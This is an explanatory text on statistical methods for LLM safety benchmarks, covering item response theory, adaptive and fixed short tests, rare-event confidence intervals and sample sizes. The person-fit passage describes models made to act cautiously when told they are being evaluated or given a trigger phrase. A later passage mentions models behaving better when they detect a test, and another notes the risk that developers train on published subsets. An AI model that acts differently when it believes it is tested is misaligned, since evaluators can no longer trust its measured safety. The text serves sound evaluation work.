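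Zhang, Patel and colleagues found one dominant scale on MultiJail, the main benchmark in their multilingual study. This doesn't contradict the other, larger study, because MultiJail contains only prompts meant to be refused and a single judge scored every response, so a separate scale for over-refusal or truthfulness couldn't appear. In the larger study, models' safety levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, which also suggests that one scale works well for benchmarks of similar requests. The cluster of less safe Grok configurations may have strengthened the dominant scale on MultiJail, because many prompts would separate that cluster from the other models.

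The evidence for one scale was borderline on XSafety. It covers a wider mix of tests, including goal hijacking, in which a prompt tries to replace the model's original instructions. This variety, along with the noise from the single pass, may have weakened the main scale.

A ranking by average score over several benchmarks can therefore depend on how many benchmarks of each kind are included. Suppose model A refuses everything, while model B refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones. With two harmful-request benchmarks and one over-refusal benchmark, B averages 73% and A averages 67%. With four harmful-request benchmarks instead of two, A leads by 80% to 76%.

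Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that averages work much better when all the scores point in the same direction. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18, and it rose to 0.78 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard. But the average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed measures how strictly a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything would come first. For most purposes, evaluators should publish separate rankings for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An evaluator who needs one ranking should choose the weights beforehand and explain them.

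### Patterns that the fit misses

Even when one scale dominates, some prompts may be related in ways the fit doesn't capture. Two prompts about forged documents, for example, may draw unsafe responses from the same models for the same reason. Yen's Q3 tests for this. For each model and prompt, the evaluator subtracts the predicted probability of a safe response from the observed result, then correlates these residuals between pairs of prompts. If the safety level explains everything the prompts have in common, the correlations should be close to zero. A correlation above 0.2 is a common warning sign.

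Zhang, Patel and colleagues reported an average Q3 of 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. These averages are reassuring but could hide a few strongly related pairs. Individual pairs are hard to judge with few models. With 61 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated prompts would typically be about 0.13 away from zero, so many pairs would pass 0.2 by chance. Calculating Q3 on data from a parameter recovery study shows how large the values get when the item response model is correct.

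Dependence between repeated responses to one prompt needs a separate test. The evaluator can group model-prompt pairs with similar predicted probabilities and measure the variance in the number of safe responses per pair within each group. If the predicted probability is 50% and each pair has ten independent responses, the variance should be 2.5. The prompt-by-model interaction from the previous section's example would raise it to about 6.4.

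The Stanford results suggest that this interaction exists in real safety data. The typical gap between predicted and observed safe rates was 13.6 points. About 9% of the responses were unsafe, so if each observed rate comes from ten responses, chance would produce a typical gap of at most about 9 points. Subtracting the variances leaves an error of roughly 10 points, which probably includes lasting differences in how models respond to particular prompts.

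### Predicting models left out of the fit

An item response model can describe the language models it was fitted to well and still work badly for new ones. To test this, the evaluator leaves out whole model families, fits the prompt parameters to the other models, estimates each left-out model's safety level from some of its responses, and predicts the rest. If the 2PL doesn't predict those responses better than the 1PL, the discrimination parameters add nothing useful. Leaving out random models is an easier test because their relatives remain in the fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompt parameters come from a particular group of models and that future models will need a new calibration.

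An item response model can also fit well overall but poorly for one language model. Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a language model's responses are, given its safety level. A model that fails easy prompts but handles hard ones safely gets a poor person-fit score, even if its average is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on 196 HarmBench prompts by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged 90% of runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest harm category, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase made it cautious. There were only about 30 runs of each kind.

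When the models were cautious on every prompt, the statistic detected only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher safety level. Comparing each model's safety level with an earlier estimate for the same model detected 84% of these runs.

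## Choosing a smaller set of informative prompts

If an item response model passes these checks, an evaluator can use its difficulty and discrimination estimates to find the prompts that separate models, then test a new model on those prompts and skip most of the rest.

### Which prompts to drop

If every model responds safely to a prompt, or every model fails it, the prompt adds the same amount to every score and can't change the ranking. Nearly unanimous prompts and prompts with low discrimination can change the ranking, but they provide little Fisher information per response, so an evaluator can drop most of them too.

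Dropping prompts changes the unsafe rate. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 400 prompts, and 300 of the 400 are prompts that no model has ever failed. Dropping those 300 raises the model's unsafe rate from 5% to 20%. To estimate the full-benchmark rate from the short test, the evaluator has to count the dropped prompts as safe or predict their results with the fitted model.

An evaluator who drops prompts assumes that a new model will handle them as earlier models did. A prompt about nerve agents that every current model refuses is useless for ranking those models, but a badly trained new model might answer it. Short tests are therefore better suited to frequent checks during development than to the final decision to release a model.

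### An adaptive test, step by step

Computerised adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, chooses each prompt according to the model's earlier responses. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used it to test language models at different stages of training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a safety level of 0, the average of the models in the fit.
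2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused prompt at the current safety level, and pick the prompt with the most.
3. Send the prompt to the model and label the response.
4. Re-estimate the safety level from all the responses so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 4 needs a prior to keep the estimate finite after the first response. With a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the new estimate is the value of θ that solves

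θ = sum of a × (x − P)

where x is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and P is the predicted chance of a safe response at θ. The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), and the 1 comes from the prior.

Suppose the benchmark has five prompts. The last three columns show the information that each unused prompt would provide at each stage of the test:

| Prompt | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | At θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = 1.12 |
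|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | Used | Used |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | Used |
| Hardest | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The test starts with the medium prompt. The model responds safely, which raises its estimated safety level to 0.49 and lowers the standard error from 1 to 0.82. The hard prompt is now the most informative, and a safe response to it raises the estimate to 1.12 and lowers the standard error to 0.66. The test then moves to the hardest prompt, and the model responds unsafely. It had only an estimated 15% chance of responding safely, so the estimate falls only slightly, to 1.01, and the standard error falls to 0.60.

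Adding the easy and weak prompts would lower the standard error only to 0.59. Using the easy, weak and medium prompts instead would give a standard error of about 0.83 for a model at this safety level.

A standard error of 0.60 is still large. Reaching 0.30 takes about 10 prompts with a discrimination of 2, or about 40 with a discrimination of 1, if their difficulty is close to the model's safety level. The test stops too early if the discriminations are overestimates, as they were in the split-half test on AdvBench.

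Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing a model when its standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On one benchmark, this took about 20 questions early in a model's training and over 80 midway through. The rule is fairly loose. If two neighbours' standard errors both equal the gap between them, the test orders them correctly only about 76% of the time. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a study on a medical benchmark, used fixed lengths such as 50 or 100 questions. Fixed lengths make costs predictable but leave some models with larger standard errors than others.

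Adaptive selection also tends to avoid faulty questions, which usually have low discrimination. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions per test with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

### Building a fixed subset

Unlike an adaptive test, a fixed subset gives every model the same prompts, so evaluators can compare models prompt by prompt and run the test with ordinary software.

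The simplest method adds up each prompt's information over all the models in the fit and keeps the prompts with the highest totals. It can select many prompts that measure the same part of the scale, where many models lie. Suppose the prompts already chosen give model A an information of 4 and model B only 0.25, so their standard errors are 0.5 and 2. One candidate prompt would add 1 to A's information, and another would add 0.25 to B's. The simplest method picks the prompt for A, which lowers A's standard error only from 0.5 to 0.45, whereas the prompt for B would lower B's from 2 to 1.41.

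A better method adds one prompt at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the sum of all the models' standard errors. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* calls this marginal Fisher information. With 51 prompts from Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial conversations, this method's rankings had a correlation of 0.87 with the full benchmark's, compared with 0.68 for the simple method. A variant takes equal numbers of prompts from four difficulty bands.

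Other methods choose prompts without an item response model. Anchor Points groups prompts that get similar labels from the same models, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the group's size. DISCO keeps the prompts on which models disagree most.

### How far six safety benchmarks could shrink

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues tested adaptive and fixed selection on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They set aside 10 models at random, fitted the 2PL to the rest and used it to choose prompts for the 10. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the short test's ranking of the 10 models and their ranking by safe rate on the full benchmark. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged the correlation over 70 to 100 random splits.

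The table shows the smallest adaptive test they tried that reached a correlation of 0.90, and how well a random selection of the same size did:

| Benchmark | Models | Prompts in full | Prompts in short test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
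| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Where adaptive testing reached 0.90, it cut the number of prompts by between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench). Random selection did just as well on HarmBench, so the reduction there was not due to item response theory. Fixed subsets chosen by marginal Fisher information cut the number of prompts on AIR-Bench by 99.8%. The abstract of *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 99.7% for adaptive selection and 99.0% for fixed subsets. Adaptive selection would then need about 17 prompts instead of 6, and fixed subsets about 57 instead of 11, so the exact reductions are uncertain.

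On SafetyBench, adaptive testing never reached a correlation of 0.90, while random selection reached it with about 556 prompts. The problem was in how adaptive testing selected prompts, not in the fitted parameters, because random prompts scored with those parameters also reached 0.97. The discriminations of 11,435 prompts were estimated from only 19 models, so many of the highest estimates were probably due to chance. The chosen prompts may also have been too similar in difficulty, since spreading a fixed subset over the four difficulty bands raised its correlation from 0.82 to 0.91.

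Spagliardi and colleagues suggest predicting the benefit of adaptive testing from the coefficient of variation of the discriminations (their standard deviation divided by their mean). This is a weak guide, because adaptive testing helped a lot on SimpleSafetyTests, which had the lowest coefficient, and hurt on SafetyBench, which had one of the highest. A trial on held-out models is more reliable.

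The savings also don't count the responses needed for the fit. The AIR-Bench data contain 467,000 responses, which the researchers took from a public leaderboard. An evaluator without such data would first have to run the full benchmark on dozens of models, which is worthwhile only if they plan to run the short test on many more.

### Short tests against random tests of the same size

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to predict full-benchmark scores as well as rankings. They randomly split their models 20 times, each time using three-quarters of the models to fit the 2PL and choose prompts, and the other quarter to test the chosen prompts. They compared each chosen set with 100 random sets of the same size. They used the same method to convert both kinds of set into predicted scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the prompts.

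With about ten prompts, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% lower error than random selection on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 prompts, its error was 4% to 21% lower. By 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

One reason may be that a benchmark has a limited number of prompts that distinguish strongly between models. An adaptive test uses them up early, while a random test includes more of them as it grows. The spread of a random sample's score also keeps shrinking with every prompt. An adaptive test, however, has to convert a safety level into a full-benchmark score, and errors in the fitted parameters don't shrink as the test gets longer.

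The researchers also built a fixed test of 25 prompts for each of their three factors. The errors are in percentage points:

| Factor | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing prompts helped most for ranking models by truthfulness and hardly at all for ranking them by contextual harm. Choosing a sensible target helped more than any method of choosing prompts. With 25 random prompts, the rank correlation with the average over all eight benchmarks was 0.65, and reversing OR-Bench-Hard, as described earlier, raised it to 0.82.

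### What a rank correlation of 0.90 leaves open

If a short test ranks ten models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its Spearman correlation with the correct ranking is still 0.94. A buyer relying on the test to choose between the two safest models would pick the wrong one, even though the test passes the 0.90 threshold.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used Anchor Points to choose 10 questions from each of several ability benchmarks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but on both, the 10 questions reliably ordered only models that were at least about 6 points apart on the full benchmark. Scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so BIG-Bench Hard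 had more easy comparisons. AIR-Bench's result probably has a similar explanation, because six yes-or-no labels per model can rank ten models well only if most of them are far apart.

Yauney and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest score gap between two models at which a short test orders them the same way as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any question-selection method to order reliably with 25 questions. With about 250 or more questions on the larger benchmarks, random selection performed about as well as the other methods, and all of them could order models 2 points apart.

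Their standard is also easier to meet than a significance test. Getting the right order 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference with 80% power requires 2.80. For the same true gap, the significance test therefore needs about 11 times as many prompts.

The full-benchmark ranking is uncertain. With 400 prompts, the order of models within a point or two of each other is partly chance, and a short test that orders them correctly gets no credit if the full run ordered them wrongly. The short test also reuses some of the full run's responses, so the two rankings agree partly because they share the same noise. This matters little when the short test uses 6 of 5,694 prompts but more when it uses 20 of 100.

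An evaluator can check both effects by running the full benchmark twice. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.81 and their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of the models' true scores would correlate at only 0.90 with one run. The evaluator should then compare the short test with a run that shares no responses with it.

### Spending the saved budget on repeats

Suppose an evaluator replaces a 400-prompt benchmark with 40 prompts that have a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty close to the models' safety levels. With a prompt-by-model interaction of the same size as in the earlier example, the standard error of θ is

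√((1 + 4/K)/(a² × n))

The standard error is 0.18 with one sample per prompt, 0.11 with five and 0.09 with ten, and it never falls below 0.08. Five samples per prompt are a reasonable choice, because the resulting 200 responses give about the same precision (0.11) as one response to each of 400 prompts that have a discrimination of 1 and are equally well matched in difficulty. But if the 40 prompts keep only 68% of their estimated discrimination, as in the AdvBench test, the standard error with five samples is 0.16, and the full benchmark is better.

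Repeats also help compare two versions of a model prompt by prompt. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses repeated responses to test each prompt for a change in the model's behavior, because a better average can hide prompts on which the new version is worse. If a prompt goes from 0 unsafe responses in 10 to 5 in 10, the model has probably changed on that prompt. An evaluator who checks 40 prompts this way should still expect up to about one false alarm. A short test also makes human labeling of every response affordable, which removes much of the uncertainty about the judge.

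### When a fixed subset goes stale

A subset of prompts chosen from old models' responses works for new models only if the new models fail in similar ways. *Scales++* (2025) calls this a "fragile assumption" and instead chooses questions by the mental skills they require. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested the assumption on seven ability datasets by using weaker models' results to choose questions for testing the top 30% of models. All but one of the methods that relied on the weaker models' results did worse than averaging scores on a random sample of questions.

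Part of the problem is that the fit gives about the same very high difficulty to all prompts that every calibration model failed, so it can't distinguish between them. A safer new model reaches these prompts quickly in an adaptive test. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting regularly with new results.

Scores can also change a lot between versions of a model. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open models on trust benchmarks and found that scores changed by 8 points on average. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse, so an evaluator can't choose prompts on the assumption that a new version will be slightly safer than the last. Publishing a subset also creates a risk that developers will train on it, which is much easier with 25 prompts than with thousands.

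An evaluator can check whether the short test still represents the full benchmark by adding 100 random prompts from the benchmark to each short test. If the short test predicts an unsafe rate of 10%, the rate on the random prompts should be between about 4% and 16%. A rate of 20% would mean that the subset no longer represents the benchmark for this model, and the evaluator should run the full benchmark and refit. This check misses small errors, so the evaluator should also compare the predicted and observed rates over several new models. A consistent difference suggests that the subset is out of date, even if the difference for each model is within the range expected by chance.

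## Comparing models that almost never fail

As models get safer, a benchmark run may produce only a handful of unsafe responses, or none. The usual formulas for confidence intervals, sample sizes and safety levels work poorly with so few unsafe responses. An evaluator can still say how high the true unsafe response rate might be, but ranking such models takes far more prompts or harder ones.

### Why the usual interval fails near zero

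If a model gives no unsafe responses to 300 prompts, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero. The 95% interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. A bootstrap gives the same interval when the data contain no failures.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how often the usual interval contains the true rate. With about 600 observations, the interval contains it 93% of the time when the true rate is 1%, 45% when it is 0.1%, and 6% when it is 0.01%. At a true rate of 0.1%, a model has a 55% chance of no failures in 600 tries, and the interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. A common rule of thumb is to use the usual formula only when at least 5 or 10 failures are expected, which takes 5,000 or 10,000 prompts at a true rate of 0.1%.

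Two other intervals work better. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the true rate instead of the observed one. Its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate and z is 1.96. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result with so few failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which so many failures, or more, would have that probability.

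Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 provides a real example, which Kaur analysed. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The table compares the intervals for that result and for a clean run of 300 prompts:

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 4 of 328 | 0.03% to 2.41% | 0.48% to 3.09% | 0.33% to 3.09% |

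Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke found that the exact interval takes about 40% more data to reach the same precision. But the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, so it is the safer choice for claiming that a model's rate is below a limit.

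### The rule of three

If a model's true unsafe rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. No failures in 300 prompts leaves a true rate of up to about 1%, and no failures in 3,000 leaves up to 0.1%. The exact interval in the table reaches 1.22% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and after a clean run of 300 prompts it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%.

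The limit applies only to failures that the judge detects. If the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 300 responses with no flags is 1.25%.

A benchmark can't rank two models if neither fails on any prompt. With 300 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.9% has a 7% chance of no failures, and a model with a rate of 0.01% has a 97% chance. If neither fails, both get the same upper limit of 1% on their failure rate.

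Estimating a low failure rate takes even more prompts than bounding it. McGrath and Burke argue that the margin of error should be proportional to the rate, and recommend a margin of 10% to 50% of it. With a 40% margin, estimating a 1% rate to between 0.6% and 1.4% takes about 2,400 prompts. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative margin takes 24,000.

### Why 300 repeats of one prompt are not enough

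Suppose a model always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the others. If an evaluator picks one prompt at random and sends it 300 times, there is a 95% chance that all 300 responses will be safe. The rule of three then correctly gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for that prompt. But the evaluator has tested only one prompt, and the exact upper limit on the failure rate across all prompts from one safe observation is 95%.

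Spreading the 300 responses over 30 prompts helps only partly. If the model always gives the same kind of response to a prompt, the evaluator has 30 observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. If every prompt has the same small chance of failure, all 300 responses count as separate observations and the limit is 1%. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from a run without failures, since there are no failures to compare across prompts. The evaluator should therefore use the number of prompts as n, unless a similar model did fail in repeated tests and its failures were scattered across prompts.

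Prompts from the same template raise the limit in the same way. With ten prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, so the limit rises from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that reducing n this way is only approximate and suggests a beta-binomial model instead.

The Claude 2 result shows how repeated sampling can make a published number ambiguous. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts with a harmful result, which was four. For one of those four, about half of the responses went wrong. Kaur points out that these figures aren't enough to calculate the unsafe rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

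Repeating one prompt is useful when that prompt itself matters, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Direct sampling is slow here too. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's responses to a single prompt. They saw four harmful responses at temperature 1 and none at 0.7, so the lower limit of the exact interval at 0.7 was zero.

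Their own method searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. However the search chooses where to look, the total is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a harmful response, provided that the judge is right and that a text that has become harmful stays harmful as it continues. The method can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

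*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability itself by importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, sample from this unsafe version, then weight each response according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, 500 direct samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use them on a model they reach only through an API.

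### What it costs to tell 0.5% from 1%

Suppose model A has a true unsafe rate of 1% and model B has 0.5%. If the models answer different prompts, one response each, the ordinary power formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005²

or the figure mentioned earlier, about 4,670 prompts per model for 80% power. At that size, the evaluator should expect about 47 failures from A and 23 from B, so the comparison rests on about 70 responses out of 9,340.

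Using the same prompts for both models helps only if they fail on the same ones:

| Overlap between the models' failures | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4,670 |
| Half of B's failures are also A's | 3,130 |
| All of B's failures are also A's | 1,560 |

Wang's rule of thumb, described earlier, gives about 3,110 prompts, close to the middle row. Repeating prompts can help, but only if failures are spread across many prompts. If every prompt had a 1% chance of failure with A and 0.5% with B, taking ten samples per prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed from 4,670 to 467.

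If one model has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under the exact McNemar test, however many prompts are used. Five failures against none gives a p-value of 0.06.

Using harder prompts reduces the required sample size more than pairing does. If an attack raised the failure rates of both models tenfold, to 10% and 5%, an unpaired comparison would take about 430 prompts instead of 4,670. But the attack could also change the models' order, since model A might fail more often on plain requests and model B on role-play. The evaluator should therefore label a ranking from harder prompts as a ranking on those prompts.

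Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures by moving towards harder prompts in stages. Their method, RARETRAP, draws a group of prompts from a fixed distribution and scores how severe each response is. It keeps the prompts with the most severe responses, generates new ones near them, and repeats until enough responses cross a severity limit. If two rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 30% of the next group crosses the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If each of the three groups has 100 prompts, direct testing with the same total of 300 would find only about one failure at that rate.

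The method works through an API, and Eshra and colleagues used it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured excessively long and repetitive responses, not harmful ones. A safety version would need a judge that can score how close a safe response came to being unsafe. The prompts are also token strings that the software derives from random numbers. As Eshra and colleagues note, the probabilities therefore allow comparisons between models but don't predict how often users would see a failure.

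### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur asks what a clean run should do to someone's opinion of a model. The argument compares an elevated unsafe rate with an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run at the elevated rate divided by the chance at the acceptable rate:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − elevated rate)/(1 − acceptable rate))^n

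By Bayes' rule, the new odds of an elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For example, someone might think both rates equally likely before a model completes the 520 prompts of AdvBench without a failure. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

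Kaur's two theorems follow from this formula. Choose the factor by which a clean run should shift the odds, and the largest number of prompts that anyone could afford. The lowest elevated rate that a clean run can address is then about

ln(factor)/(largest n × (1 − acceptable rate/elevated rate))

A benchmark within the prompt limit can shift the odds by the chosen factor only above this rate. With a limit of 100,000 prompts and a factor of 2, the rate is about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000.

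Kaur's table of required sample sizes applies the formula to four elevated rates:

| What a clean run should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of happening at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
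| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's study has 2,100 prompts, enough to support every claim in the 1% column, only the weakest claim at 0.1%, and none at lower rates. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on evidence other than benchmark runs with no failures for rare and catastrophic harms.

The factor should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and both rates seem equally likely beforehand, the clean run has to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

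The number of prompts needed also depends on which failure rate counts as acceptable. In Kaur's table, a clean run must distinguish an elevated rate from one half as large, which is a demanding test. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated rate, reaching a factor of 10 at an elevated rate of 1% would take 255 prompts instead of 458.

The theorems assume independent prompts, a fixed labelling rule and a limited budget. A stricter labelling rule counts more responses as unsafe and can raise a category above the boundary. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean run is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The theorems also cover only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions.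 But the users were mostly ordinary people, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Kaur finds that, when an evaluator is deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both runs are evidence for the acceptable rate of 0.5%, since the evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. The result therefore doesn't show that a clean run outweighs evidence of danger. A harmful response that others can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, and no number of clean runs can disprove that.

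The same formula applies to a whole red-team campaign, in which an expert adapts each attempt to the model's earlier responses. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also breaks 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns shift the odds by a factor of less than 8. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, the evaluator has to run the campaign on reference models known to be unsafe or safe, and count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

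### Whether item response theory separates models at the ceiling

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* concludes that item response theory ranks the safest models more finely than raw scores do. On the 1,000 prompts of Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. A two-parameter logistic (2PL) model estimated safety levels from 1.19 to 6.06 for these 67, so two models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by "nearly five standard units".

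The standard error of θ shows how much of that spread the data can support. It grows quickly as failures become rare, as these values for a discrimination of 1 and one response per prompt show:

| Chance of a safe response | Standard error of θ, 100 prompts | Standard error of θ, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 95.7% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 98% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.32 |
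| 99.9% | 3.16 | 1.00 |

A safe rate of 95.7% means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000, and 99.9% means one. This difference between the two ends of the group is far too large to be chance, but it is already visible in the raw scores. Most of the item response model's apparent gain in resolution comes from the change of scale, since the log-odds of a safe response are 3.1 at 95.7% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Converting the raw scores to log-odds would spread them out in the same way without fitting the model.

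The data give much weaker support for ranking neighbouring models. A model with 10 unsafe responses and one with 5 differ by about 0.7 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.55, so the difference isn't significant. At the very top, a model's log-odds would have fallen by 0.7 if the judge had flagged two of its responses instead of one. The researchers counted a response as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category, so some of these failures may be mild.

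Each of the 67 models with a safe rate above 95% gave at most 49 unsafe responses, which allows only 50 possible raw scores, so some of the models must be tied. Item response theory separates tied models by which prompts they failed, because prompts with a high discrimination count for more. These differences could be real, but they depend on discriminations estimated from only 77 models, few of which failed any given prompt. On every benchmark in the study, the ranking by θ correlated at 0.97 or higher with the ranking by raw score, so item response theory changed the order little.

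The "standard units" are also misleading. They refer to the normal prior, under which only 12% of models would have a safety level above 1.19, but about 87% of these models did. The prior also strongly affects estimates at the top of the scale. By the equation for θ in the previous section, if a language model's estimate is 6.06 and the discrimination is 1, the fitted model predicts about six more unsafe responses than the language model gave.

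An evaluator can test whether θ separates models better than the raw score, without collecting new data, by splitting the 1,000 prompts into random halves. The claim holds if θ estimated from one half predicts the models' failures on the other half better than the raw score from the first half does. The prompts' discriminations should be estimated from other models, so that the tested models' own failures don't influence the weights.

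Sampling ten responses per prompt would show whether a model with 10 failures is really less safe than one with 5 on these particular prompts. If the failure rates stayed the same, the gap would grow to about four standard errors. But if the same 5 and 10 prompts failed every time, the comparison would still depend on those few prompts, and the ranking might change with a new set.

Harder prompts would improve precision more. Reaching a standard error of 0.20 takes about 25,000 prompts that a model handles safely 99.9% of the time, 1,280 at 98%, or 100 at 50%. The harder prompts have to measure the same kind of safety as the original ones, though. If they are jailbreaks and the original prompts are plain requests, the evaluator should first check that one scale fits both.

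## Turning scores into ranks and grades

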